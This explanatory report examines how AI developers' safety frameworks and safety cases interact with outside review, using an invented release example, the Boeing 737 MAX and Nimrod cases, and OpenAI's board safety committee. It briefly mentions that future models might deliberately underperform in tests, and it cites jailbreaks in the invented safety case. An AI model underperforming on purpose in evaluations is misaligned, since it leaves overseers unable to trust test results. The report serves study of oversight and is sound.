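# How AI Companies' Internal Safety Procedures Interact with Outside Regulatory Review

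## Who decides on a release and who can check the decision

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Its own staff decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. They test it for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards and record a decision. Until recently, outsiders had almost no formal part in this process. Since 2025, laws, government testing programmes and a few direct orders have begun to affect the decision. The company's procedure now has to operate alongside external review, in which a body the company does not control examines the decision or the evidence behind it.

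The internal procedure centres on the safety framework, a written policy in which the company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards each one requires and who decides. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the twelve documents by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

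### From final training to release

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model, Heron. The company and the model are invented, but the steps follow the published frameworks.

The safety team first tests whether Heron can do particular harmful things. The threats METR found most often in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. In one common test, an uplift trial, the team compares how well two groups of non-experts do a task, one with the model's help and one without. These tests show only what the testers manage to get the model to do, so a capable model can look harmless if they prompt it badly or give it no tools. Seven of the twelve companies say they will test in a way that avoids this underestimate. Nine say when or how often they will test, usually during training, just before release and after it.

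Next the team compares the results with the framework's thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is the point at which a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create a known threat. Anthropic's nearest equivalent, in the version METR compared, is the ability to "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Under either wording, somebody has to judge borderline results, such as whether Heron's help is meaningful if novices using it complete a third more of the steps than novices without it. xAI and Magic, two smaller developers, rely more on numerical benchmarks. This removes some judgement from the comparison, but the developers still have to use judgement when choosing the benchmark and cut-off.

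If the team concludes that Heron has crossed the biology threshold, the framework calls for safeguards. All twelve companies describe measures on the released model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and eleven describe protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine of the twelve state conditions for holding back a release, and eight state conditions for stopping development.

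In the internal review that follows, people outside the testing team read the results and may send them back for more work. Named people or a committee then record their decision that the model may go into use, which is called the sign-off. Companies differ in who signs off and who can overrule that decision (OpenAI's board has a safety committee with a role in this). On release day the company publishes a system card, which reports its tests and safeguards. By then its own engineers may have been working with Heron for weeks. A company's use of a model for its own work is called internal deployment, and it means that risk can begin before the public release.

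### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one model is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, whereas a framework covers every model a company makes. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the idea to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that obeying design rules was enough to make a system safe. A safety case has an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which they hold. The reader is supposed to assume the system is unsafe until persuaded otherwise. "We tested it with the best available methods" does not count as a safety claim, because it describes the testing process and not how safe the system is.

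As Buhl and colleagues point out, the safety case has to justify the company's framework, including its choice of thresholds, as well as show that the company followed it. A company could follow every step and still release a dangerous model because it had set a threshold at the wrong level.

A short safety case for Heron might run like this, with all figures invented.

| Claim | The company's evidence | What an outsider would need to test it |
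|---|---|---|
| Top claim: for the next twelve months, public access to Heron through the company's website does not materially raise the chance that someone with basic scientific training builds a biological weapon. | The two supporting claims below. | A definition of "materially", and reasons to think the two supporting claims cover every route to harm. |
| Supporting claim: such a person cannot get past Heron's safeguards. | Forty hired testers tried for 2,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model so that it gets past its safeguards), and the company fixed both. | The transcripts, the testers' qualifications, proof that they attacked the same version the public will get, and a chance to attack it independently. |
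| Supporting claim: if someone does get past them, the company notices and closes the account in time. | Staff hid 200 staged misuse conversations in ordinary traffic. Monitors caught 188, typically within three hours. | The staged conversations, the twelve misses, staffing records for nights and weekends, and some basis for thinking three hours is fast enough. |

The top claim is incomplete because neither supporting claim covers theft. A thief who copied Heron's weights could run the model with no filter and no account to close. A reader can find this gap from the argument alone, without using the model, which is much of the appeal of writing the argument down. However, rereading the argument can't show whether the jailbreak figures are reliable. The forty testers may have been unimaginative, or the two fixes may have opened a third gap.

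In the usual process, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker receives the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with companies, has promoted the method. Around the start of 2025, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that they expected safety cases to be most useful for decisions inside companies for the time being, and that nobody could yet produce a full and correct one. They did not know how best to state the top claim or quantify confidence in an argument, and they left open whether future models might deliberately underperform in tests. Earlier critics of safety cases in other industries complained that a polished argument gives false assurance when few people can review it properly.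 There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners believe in them. Since the AISI paper, Anthropic has published risk reports that argue in a similar form.

### What an outside body can do

Anyone can read what a company publishes, which is the weakest form of power over a release. A careful reader of Heron's system card can check whether the company ran the tests its framework promised, but has to trust the reported numbers.

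A body that can demand documents can check more of the decision, because it can ask for the transcripts, the twelve missed conversations and any memo in which an employee objected to the launch. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), a proposal for regulating AI, includes this kind of access among the duties a law could place on firms. But this check still relies on documents the company wrote. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes US food inspectors who visited each fish processor once a year to examine a single product line. About half the time that line was not running, and the inspectors could only read the firm's paperwork.

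Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before its public release, reduces this dependence. The testers often come from a government institute such as AISI or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. In Heron's case, they could attack the safeguards themselves. How much they learn depends on whether they get the final version, whether the company also lets them test it with the safeguards off, and how many days they have.

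An inspector goes into the company, questions staff and watches them work. Heron's second supporting claim is mostly about how an organisation behaves, so an inspector could check it directly by observing the monitoring room on a Sunday night. US environmental inspectors can similarly arrive unannounced at a chemical plant to see whether the firm follows its own accident-prevention plan.

The strongest power a regulator can have is to block a release or order a model off the market. Canada's regulator must approve a fish processor's safety plan before the processor uses it, while the American regulator reviews plans after they are in use. This timing matters more for AI models because, although a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, no order can retrieve the copies once the company has published the weights.

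A government that can forbid a release but has nobody able to test the model will end up relying on the company's account of the model when it decides. In practice, a body's review capacity matters most. This is the staff, skill, time, access and legal power it has to test what a company tells it.

### Four relations between procedure and review

A company's procedure constrains a decision when the company would have acted differently without the procedure. For example, Heron's product team wants to launch on the first of the month, but the framework requires a working filter and the filter is not ready, so Heron delays the launch by six weeks.

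The company's internal procedure informs outside review when outside reviewers use what it produced. For example, a government institute receives Heron's safety case, sees how much of it depends on the jailbreak tests, and assigns its best people to repeat them.

Substitution happens when officials rely on a company's internal procedure instead of an outside check. For example, an agency has the right to test Heron but no testers available, so an official reads the sign-off memo and ends the review without testing.

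Shielding happens when a procedure protects a decision from challenge or punishment merely by existing. Suppose someone is harmed through Heron and sues. The judge sees a framework, a committee and a signature, and concludes that the company took care without asking whether the filter worked.

One procedure can affect the same release in several of these ways. The six-week delay constrains the release, and it may also persuade the agency that it doesn't need to run its own tests.

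Lawyers and sociologists have studied shielding in other fields for decades. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec observed that US law in areas from the environment to health care reduces or removes the liability of organisations that can show "effective" internal compliance structures, but found little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues described how grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies come to symbolise compliance with anti-discrimination law. In a representative sample of federal judicial opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Krieger, Best and Edelman found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge inferred fair treatment from the presence of such structures without scrutinising them. A legislature can also create a shield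 on purpose through a safe harbour, a legal rule that limits a company's liability if it has followed specified steps. Whether the public gains depends on whether those steps reduce harm.

Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a company's safety procedure can actually stop a release. If a model passes every test and launches on time, its system card looks much the same whether or not the procedure could have blocked it. Delays, refusals and overruled decisions reveal more, but a company has little reason to publicise them.

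### Why regulators rely on company procedures

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite explained that regulators cannot ignore company procedures and check everything themselves, because no state can afford enough inspectors. In 1968 the American securities dealers' own association inspected 45 per cent of its members. A year later, government inspectors reached 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association.

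Company inspectors also see more than government inspectors do. At one Australian drug plant, three inspectors from the American parent company visited unannounced twice a year, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one person for one day a year, with notice. Insiders can also set traps, which government inspectors have no legal right to do. One quality manager slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether staff would report them or record them as 100 per cent strength.

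Firms that are better able to regulate themselves are not necessarily more willing to do so, which Braithwaite called the fundamental weakness of voluntary schemes. As a remedy, he proposed enforced self-regulation, in which the government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back, after hearing from citizens' groups and other interested parties. The company sets up an internal compliance group to enforce the rules, and the agency audits that group and makes occasional spot checks of its own. Breaking the approved rules is an offence.

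Coglianese and Lazer reached a similar idea by asking where in a firm's work a regulator can best intervene. A regulator can prescribe a technology, which works when firms are alike and their methods are stable, or set a required result, which works when the result is easy to measure. When firms vary and results are hard to measure, both approaches fail, and the remaining option is to regulate how firms plan. This is management-based regulation, in which the law requires firms to identify their hazards, decide how to control them, and keep records of what they do. Their main example is food, where inspectors could not detect bacteria by looking at and smelling carcasses, and laboratory results sometimes came back after the meat had to ship. Regulators therefore required each plant to find the points in its process where contamination could be controlled, set a limit for each point, monitor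 it, and plan a correction. An AI safety framework, with its thresholds, tests and required safeguards, has much the same structure.

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI fits the theory well. Models differ from one another, change quickly and have too many uses for a regulator to write a single design standard or performance test. Measurement is even harder for catastrophic risks, because everyone hopes the outcome that matters will never occur.

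### The conditions, and compliance on paper

Both theories depend on demanding conditions. Braithwaite's main condition is that the people who can say no must be independent. The compliance director should answer to the chief executive or a board committee, never to the managers whose output is at stake. In some American drug companies, the quality director must sign off on each batch, and only the president can overrule that decision, in writing. Braithwaite wanted the law to go further and require the director to report every overruling to the agency or face prosecution. If a frontier developer had the same duty, the regulator would learn of overrulings that a system card need not mention.

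Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's incentives. C is the cost of planning, and M is the payoff from carrying out the plan, which may be negative and which the firm learns only after planning. P1 is the penalty the firm expects for not planning, and P2 is the penalty it expects for planning but not following through. Without penalties, the firm plans only if the expected value of M exceeds C, and carries out the plan only if M turns out to be positive. They consider it most common for neither condition to hold, in which case the regulator needs both penalties. Once the firm has a plan, it will carry it out only if doing so costs less than P2. Since P1 and P2 are expected penalties, they depend on the chance of detection as well as the size of the fine. If the agency cannot tell a serious plan from a hollow one, P1 is close to zero whatever penalty the statute sets.

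In the model, the prospect of regulation can also discourage a firm from planning. Suppose planning has a one in ten chance of uncovering a change that saves the firm $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a one in ten chance that planning uncovers a safety measure that the regulator will force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The firm now expects to lose $100,000 by planning, so it prefers not to look. A developer whose tests may trigger expensive safeguards has the same incentive, which gives outsiders good reason to care how hard the company tried to find the dangerous capability.

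The regulator needs access to the data behind the plan, the expertise to judge whether the plan fits the data, and a way to check that the firm carries it out. Otherwise firms may treat planning as a formality. This is the standard objection to the approach, and neither work resolves it. Braithwaite admitted he had no satisfactory answer to the charge that companies would write rules to suit themselves, beyond observing that they evade government-written rules too. Coglianese and Lazer add that the hazards only the firm knows enough to find are often the ones it can most easily conceal.

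The American food-safety programme shows how outside review can fall short in practice. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the firm's hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors in every plant it regulated, who could see whether staff followed the firm's safety plan but lacked the training to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years.

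Yet after the programme began, the share of meat samples containing *Salmonella* fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product. There was no control group, so other causes may account for part of the fall. A Massachusetts law that required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to act on the plans, also looked successful. About 80 per cent of surveyed facilities carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. Toxic emissions fell steeply there, but they also fell faster than the national average in many nearby states without such a law. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that such strategies can help but are not reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

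The meat figures are the most encouraging of these results, but in that programme the government kept inspectors on site and tested the meat against set limits for bacteria, in addition to reading plans. The figures are therefore weak support for a system in which the regulator has only the company's documents.

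## The Boeing 737 MAX and the Nimrod safety case

Aviation regulators have relied on manufacturers' own engineers for decades, and two cases show how that reliance can fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In both cases the aircraft had already been judged safe through an internal process, and investigators later examined how that judgment had been reached.

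### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

An airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that its design meets the safety rules. The FAA delegates most of this work to manufacturers. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, a manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who examine designs and test results and decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether they comply. Boeing joined the programme in 2009. It chose the engineers for its unit and they reported to its managers, whereas under an older arrangement the FAA had appointed individual engineers at the company and they had reported to the agency. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 40 people oversaw them.

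The FAA could keep the riskiest items for its own engineers. To choose them well, it had to know which parts of a design were new and dangerous, and it learned this largely from Boeing.

Boeing had reasons to make changes look small. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so the FAA concentrated on what differed from earlier models. Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

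### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. In the original design, MCAS could move that part by about 0.6 degrees, and it activated only at high speed, when the aircraft was pitched steeply into the airflow and under high acceleration.

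In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The new version could move the horizontal stabilizer by 2.5 degrees each time it activated, and it no longer needed the acceleration signal. It relied on one of the two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down, then do it again after the pilots corrected it.

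Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and cut power to the tail surface. Boeing therefore rated a failure as less than catastrophic, and the rules allowed the system to depend on a single sensor. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator without simulating the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

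After the 2016 change, Boeing reassessed the danger internally and left the hazard rating unchanged. It did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not. The safety assessment the FAA had still described the earlier, weaker version of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that separate groups had received fragments of information about MCAS, which made it hard for anyone at the FAA to see what the whole system could do.

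Poor communication explains only part of this. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. A year earlier, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this test.

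In 2016 a Boeing technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials responsible for training believed that MCAS operated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and they agreed. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

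### Two crashes and a change in the law

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit worked out that the crew should cut power to the tail surface, and the plane landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the remedy. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than twenty times, and the aircraft hit the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

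In a December 2018 risk analysis, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The agency had already sent pilots emergency instructions, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA had its own analysis and the power to ground the fleet before this second crash, so missing information cannot explain the whole failure.

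The House committee concluded that Boeing had failed in designing the aircraft and that the FAA had failed in overseeing Boeing, and it attributed the FAA's failure to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the most important finding here, that the FAA had an incomplete picture of MCAS, does not depend on the committee, because the inspector general and the international panel also reached it.

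Delegation is a form of substitution that the law permits, in which a company employee's finding takes the place of the agency's. Certification also offered some shielding in this case, because after the crashes both Boeing and the FAA suggested that it had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the regulations needed to be fixed.

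Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves each person a manufacturer selects for its unit. It may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose details of any system that can take control of a safety-critical function without a crew command. Managers who interfere with unit members face civil penalties.

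The law also created an expert panel to examine companies with delegated powers. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that reduced the opportunities for retaliation against the unit's members, but that some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs. So at Boeing the reform had only partly met Braithwaite's condition that the people who can say no must be independent.

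### How the Nimrod safety case was made

The Nimrod had no outside regulator comparable to the FAA. The Ministry of Defence operated the aircraft, set its safety rules and paid for its safety case. Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, and the Nimrod's went through three phases between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

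The work should have uncovered an old design flaw. A duct carrying very hot air ran through a compartment low in the fuselage, where leaked or overflowing fuel could reach it. Three sets of modifications, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, had created the danger. In November 2004, while the project was still under way, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The ministry later asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to examine the wider causes of the accident, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

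The safety case contained factual errors about the compartment where the fire began. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up after the review, lists several of them in the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* it now gives to safety-case writers.

| Statement in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment. | The compartment had neither. |
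| The hot-air duct was in use only during engine start. | Crews used it routinely in flight to supply extra air conditioning. |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside it. | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition. |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | In 1988 there were 30 coupling leaks a year. |

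The engineers and aircrew who worked on the Nimrod could have corrected the statement about the duct immediately, but hardly any of them knew the safety case existed.

BAE Systems also left much of the analysis unfinished. According to the review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reprints as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the company left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". These included Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

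Either QinetiQ or the project team could have discovered this by reading the reports. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team had given the job to a relatively junior person with little supervision, and also signed off without reading the reports carefully. When the team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself, it rated H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

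According to the review, the underlying problem was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They thought they were documenting a known fact, so they had little reason to look for evidence against it. Haddon-Cave therefore judged the safety case a paperwork exercise. It had taken four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, and in his view it had made matters worse by giving people false confidence.

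The ministry had meanwhile weakened its own checks. In 1998 an internal airworthiness team warned that falling resources and rising demands threatened the safe operation of the Nimrod fleet, and officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how the logistics organisation then had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years. The ministry also abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits and removed a layer of senior supervision. The head of the project team told the review that he had felt "abandoned".

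After the review was published, BAE Systems said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The statement has some basis, since most of the wreckage disappeared and investigators had to work from photographs and recording equipment. They could not say for certain whether the fuel came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling or from a leak. In either case, the safety case had wrongly described the compartment and left its main fire hazard unassessed.

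### The case for delegation and for safety cases

The main argument for delegation is that manufacturers have the expertise. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even then, the agency would struggle to recruit people who knew a new design as well as its builders. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation should continue.

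That defence is strongest for familiar technology. An engineer who has approved twenty similar fuel pumps knows how they fail, and so does the rest of the industry. MCAS was new, and its danger depended on how pilots would react when startled, so years of experience approving 737 parts were less useful. The 2020 law reflects this distinction. Before delegating approval of a critical system, the FAA must examine how people will react to it.

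Haddon-Cave also defended safety cases, calling them "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the military keep them but stop outsourcing them to industry, give operators and maintainers a major role in writing them, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry rejected the new name and method. Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have found the fire hazard and saved XV230. His judgement is plausible, because the RAF and BAE Systems already had the information, but it is about a hypothetical safety case.

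Britain's offshore oil industry is a better example of what happens when an outside regulator can reject a safety case. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that an operator should use a safety case to demonstrate to itself that its activities were safe, and should keep discussing the case with a regulator. Regulations of 1992 required every offshore installation to have a safety case, and an operator could not run an installation until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had accepted it. HSE had also taken over responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which had been promoting oil production while regulating its safety.

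Under this system, British law sets a goal, to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the operator has to show how it will meet that goal. The regulator does not prescribe each valve and firewall. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer and a prominent critic of safety cases, described goal-setting regulation as focused on measurable outcomes. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replied that goals need not be numerical, and that British courts had interpreted this one for many years before Parliament put it into the 1974 Health and Safety at Work Act. Operators and inspectors therefore already understood the legal standard they shared.

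No fire or explosion on a British platform since Piper Alpha has killed as many people. This is weaker evidence for the new rules than it seems, because such disasters are rare under any regime. If the old rules would have led to one every 25 years on average, and the new rules had no effect, the chance of going 30 years without one would still be about 30 per cent.

More frequent events allow a better comparison. The US commission on Deepwater Horizon, the 2010 oil-rig explosion in the Gulf of Mexico, reported that between 2004 and 2009 the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American than in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. American regulation relied more on prescriptive rules. However, the European figure includes Norway, which did not use the British system of accepted safety cases, and working conditions differ. The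 number of oil and gas leaks reported to HSE has also fallen since the 1990s, but so has production.

HSE's inspections showed that an offshore installation could have an accepted safety case and still be poorly maintained. Between 2004 and 2007, its inspectors visited nearly 100 installations and found widespread problems with the maintenance of safety-critical equipment. They could find these problems because they examined the equipment on site.

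Britain's railways also used safety cases, and Lord Cullen examined them after the 1999 Ladbroke Grove crash. A former railway inspector told his inquiry that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. In *Safety Cases*, Habli and colleagues propose closer study of how, and in what circumstances, safety cases meet their intended needs. For now, the offshore record moderately supports safety cases combined with a regulator that can refuse permission and inspect the site, but it provides little evidence about safety cases without such a regulator.

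### Failures to look for in later cases

A safety analysis becomes outdated if it isn't revised when the product changes. It is current only if it describes the version in use, with its present powers and users, and the MCAS assessment held by the FAA did not. It also helps to ask who can consult the document. The Nimrod safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, so the people who flew and repaired the aircraft could hardly have kept it up to date. Feakins and colleagues make a similar criticism of safety cases for AI models, which tend to focus on the decision to deploy, whereas in other industries a safety case runs from the start of development until the system is retired.

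A reader can often spot an assumed conclusion by looking at when the safety analysis was done. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, describes the "apologetic safety case", in which engineers finish a design, discover a problem and then look for reasons why it is acceptable. The Military Aviation Authority therefore advises starting the safety case early enough to influence the design. A reader can also ask whether the analysis ever led to a redesign, a delay or a limit on use. If it never did, the product may have been safe from the beginning, but the reader needs other evidence of that.

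A checker may be paid and promoted by the party it checks, or may get all its information from that party. In a 2016 internal survey that the House committee obtained, 39 per cent of responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A formally independent checker can fail too, as QinetiQ did. The quality of a check also depends on whether the checker reads the underlying evidence, has the skill to challenge it and does any tests of its own.

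Withholding information from the regulator is the hardest failure for outsiders to detect, because the remaining documents can look complete. After 346 people had died, the House committee learned from internal records and whistleblowers much of what Boeing had not told the FAA. Before an accident, an outsider can at least find out whether the company is legally required to report design changes and bad test results, what the penalty is for hiding them, and whether an employee who disagrees can go directly to the regulator.

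## OpenAI's safety committee and the attorneys general

At OpenAI, a group of staff advises on whether to release a model, executives decide, and a committee of directors can block the release. Since October 2025, the committee's power has also been part of agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the two states' chief legal officers, who can go to court to defend it.

### From the advisory group to the board

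The staff body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework, the group recommends which safeguards a model needs. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. Leadership then makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group therefore cannot stop a release by itself, and leadership can also hold back a model the group recommends releasing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, also gives the group an advisory role.

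The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above both. In November 2025 it had four members, and its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee in 2024. The committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release.

Outsiders have no regular way to learn when these levels disagree, since a system card doesn't have to mention it. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

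### The GPT-4 tests in India

OpenAI had an earlier approval body, the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor at the time. The board's job was to review the two companies' most capable models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India without the board's approval. The test version used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced.

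The public learned of the tests in India in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described them to The New York Times. Kokotajlo had heard that the joint board learned of the tests only through reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to prevent a wider launch. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The company later confirmed that they had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand. In a statement to the newspaper, OpenAI defended its safety record in general terms.

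OpenAI's directors also learned of the tests by accident. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that an employee told an independent director about them after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned them.

Nobody asked the joint board for a decision, so the process failed before the board could be overruled, which is the failure most people worry about. Any later committee with a veto has the same weakness unless someone is required to bring it the decision before users have the model.

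### What the 2025 agreements require

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a commercial subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would have lost that control and focused on charitable projects.

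State attorneys general supervise charities, so Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, each had a say in OpenAI's restructuring plan. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's are all of humanity. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out California's conditions. Delaware's were nearly the same, judging by the summary in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

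The safety committee must belong to the nonprofit, not the company. A contract between the two must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On paper, this lets the committee correct for a poorly set threshold.

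The agreements also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Only the nonprofit can appoint directors, and it can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by campaigners who had opposed the original plan.

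The committee is only partly independent of the company. Its chair may not sit on the company's board, though he can attend all its meetings and must receive the safety information its directors get. The rule does not cover the other three members, who were all company directors when the restructuring closed, because the nonprofit and company boards had the same members apart from Kolter. OpenAI had a year to find at least one more director who would serve only the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in a follow-up that OpenAI had not named one by September 2026. The two directors OpenAI had added that summer joined both boards, and both directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

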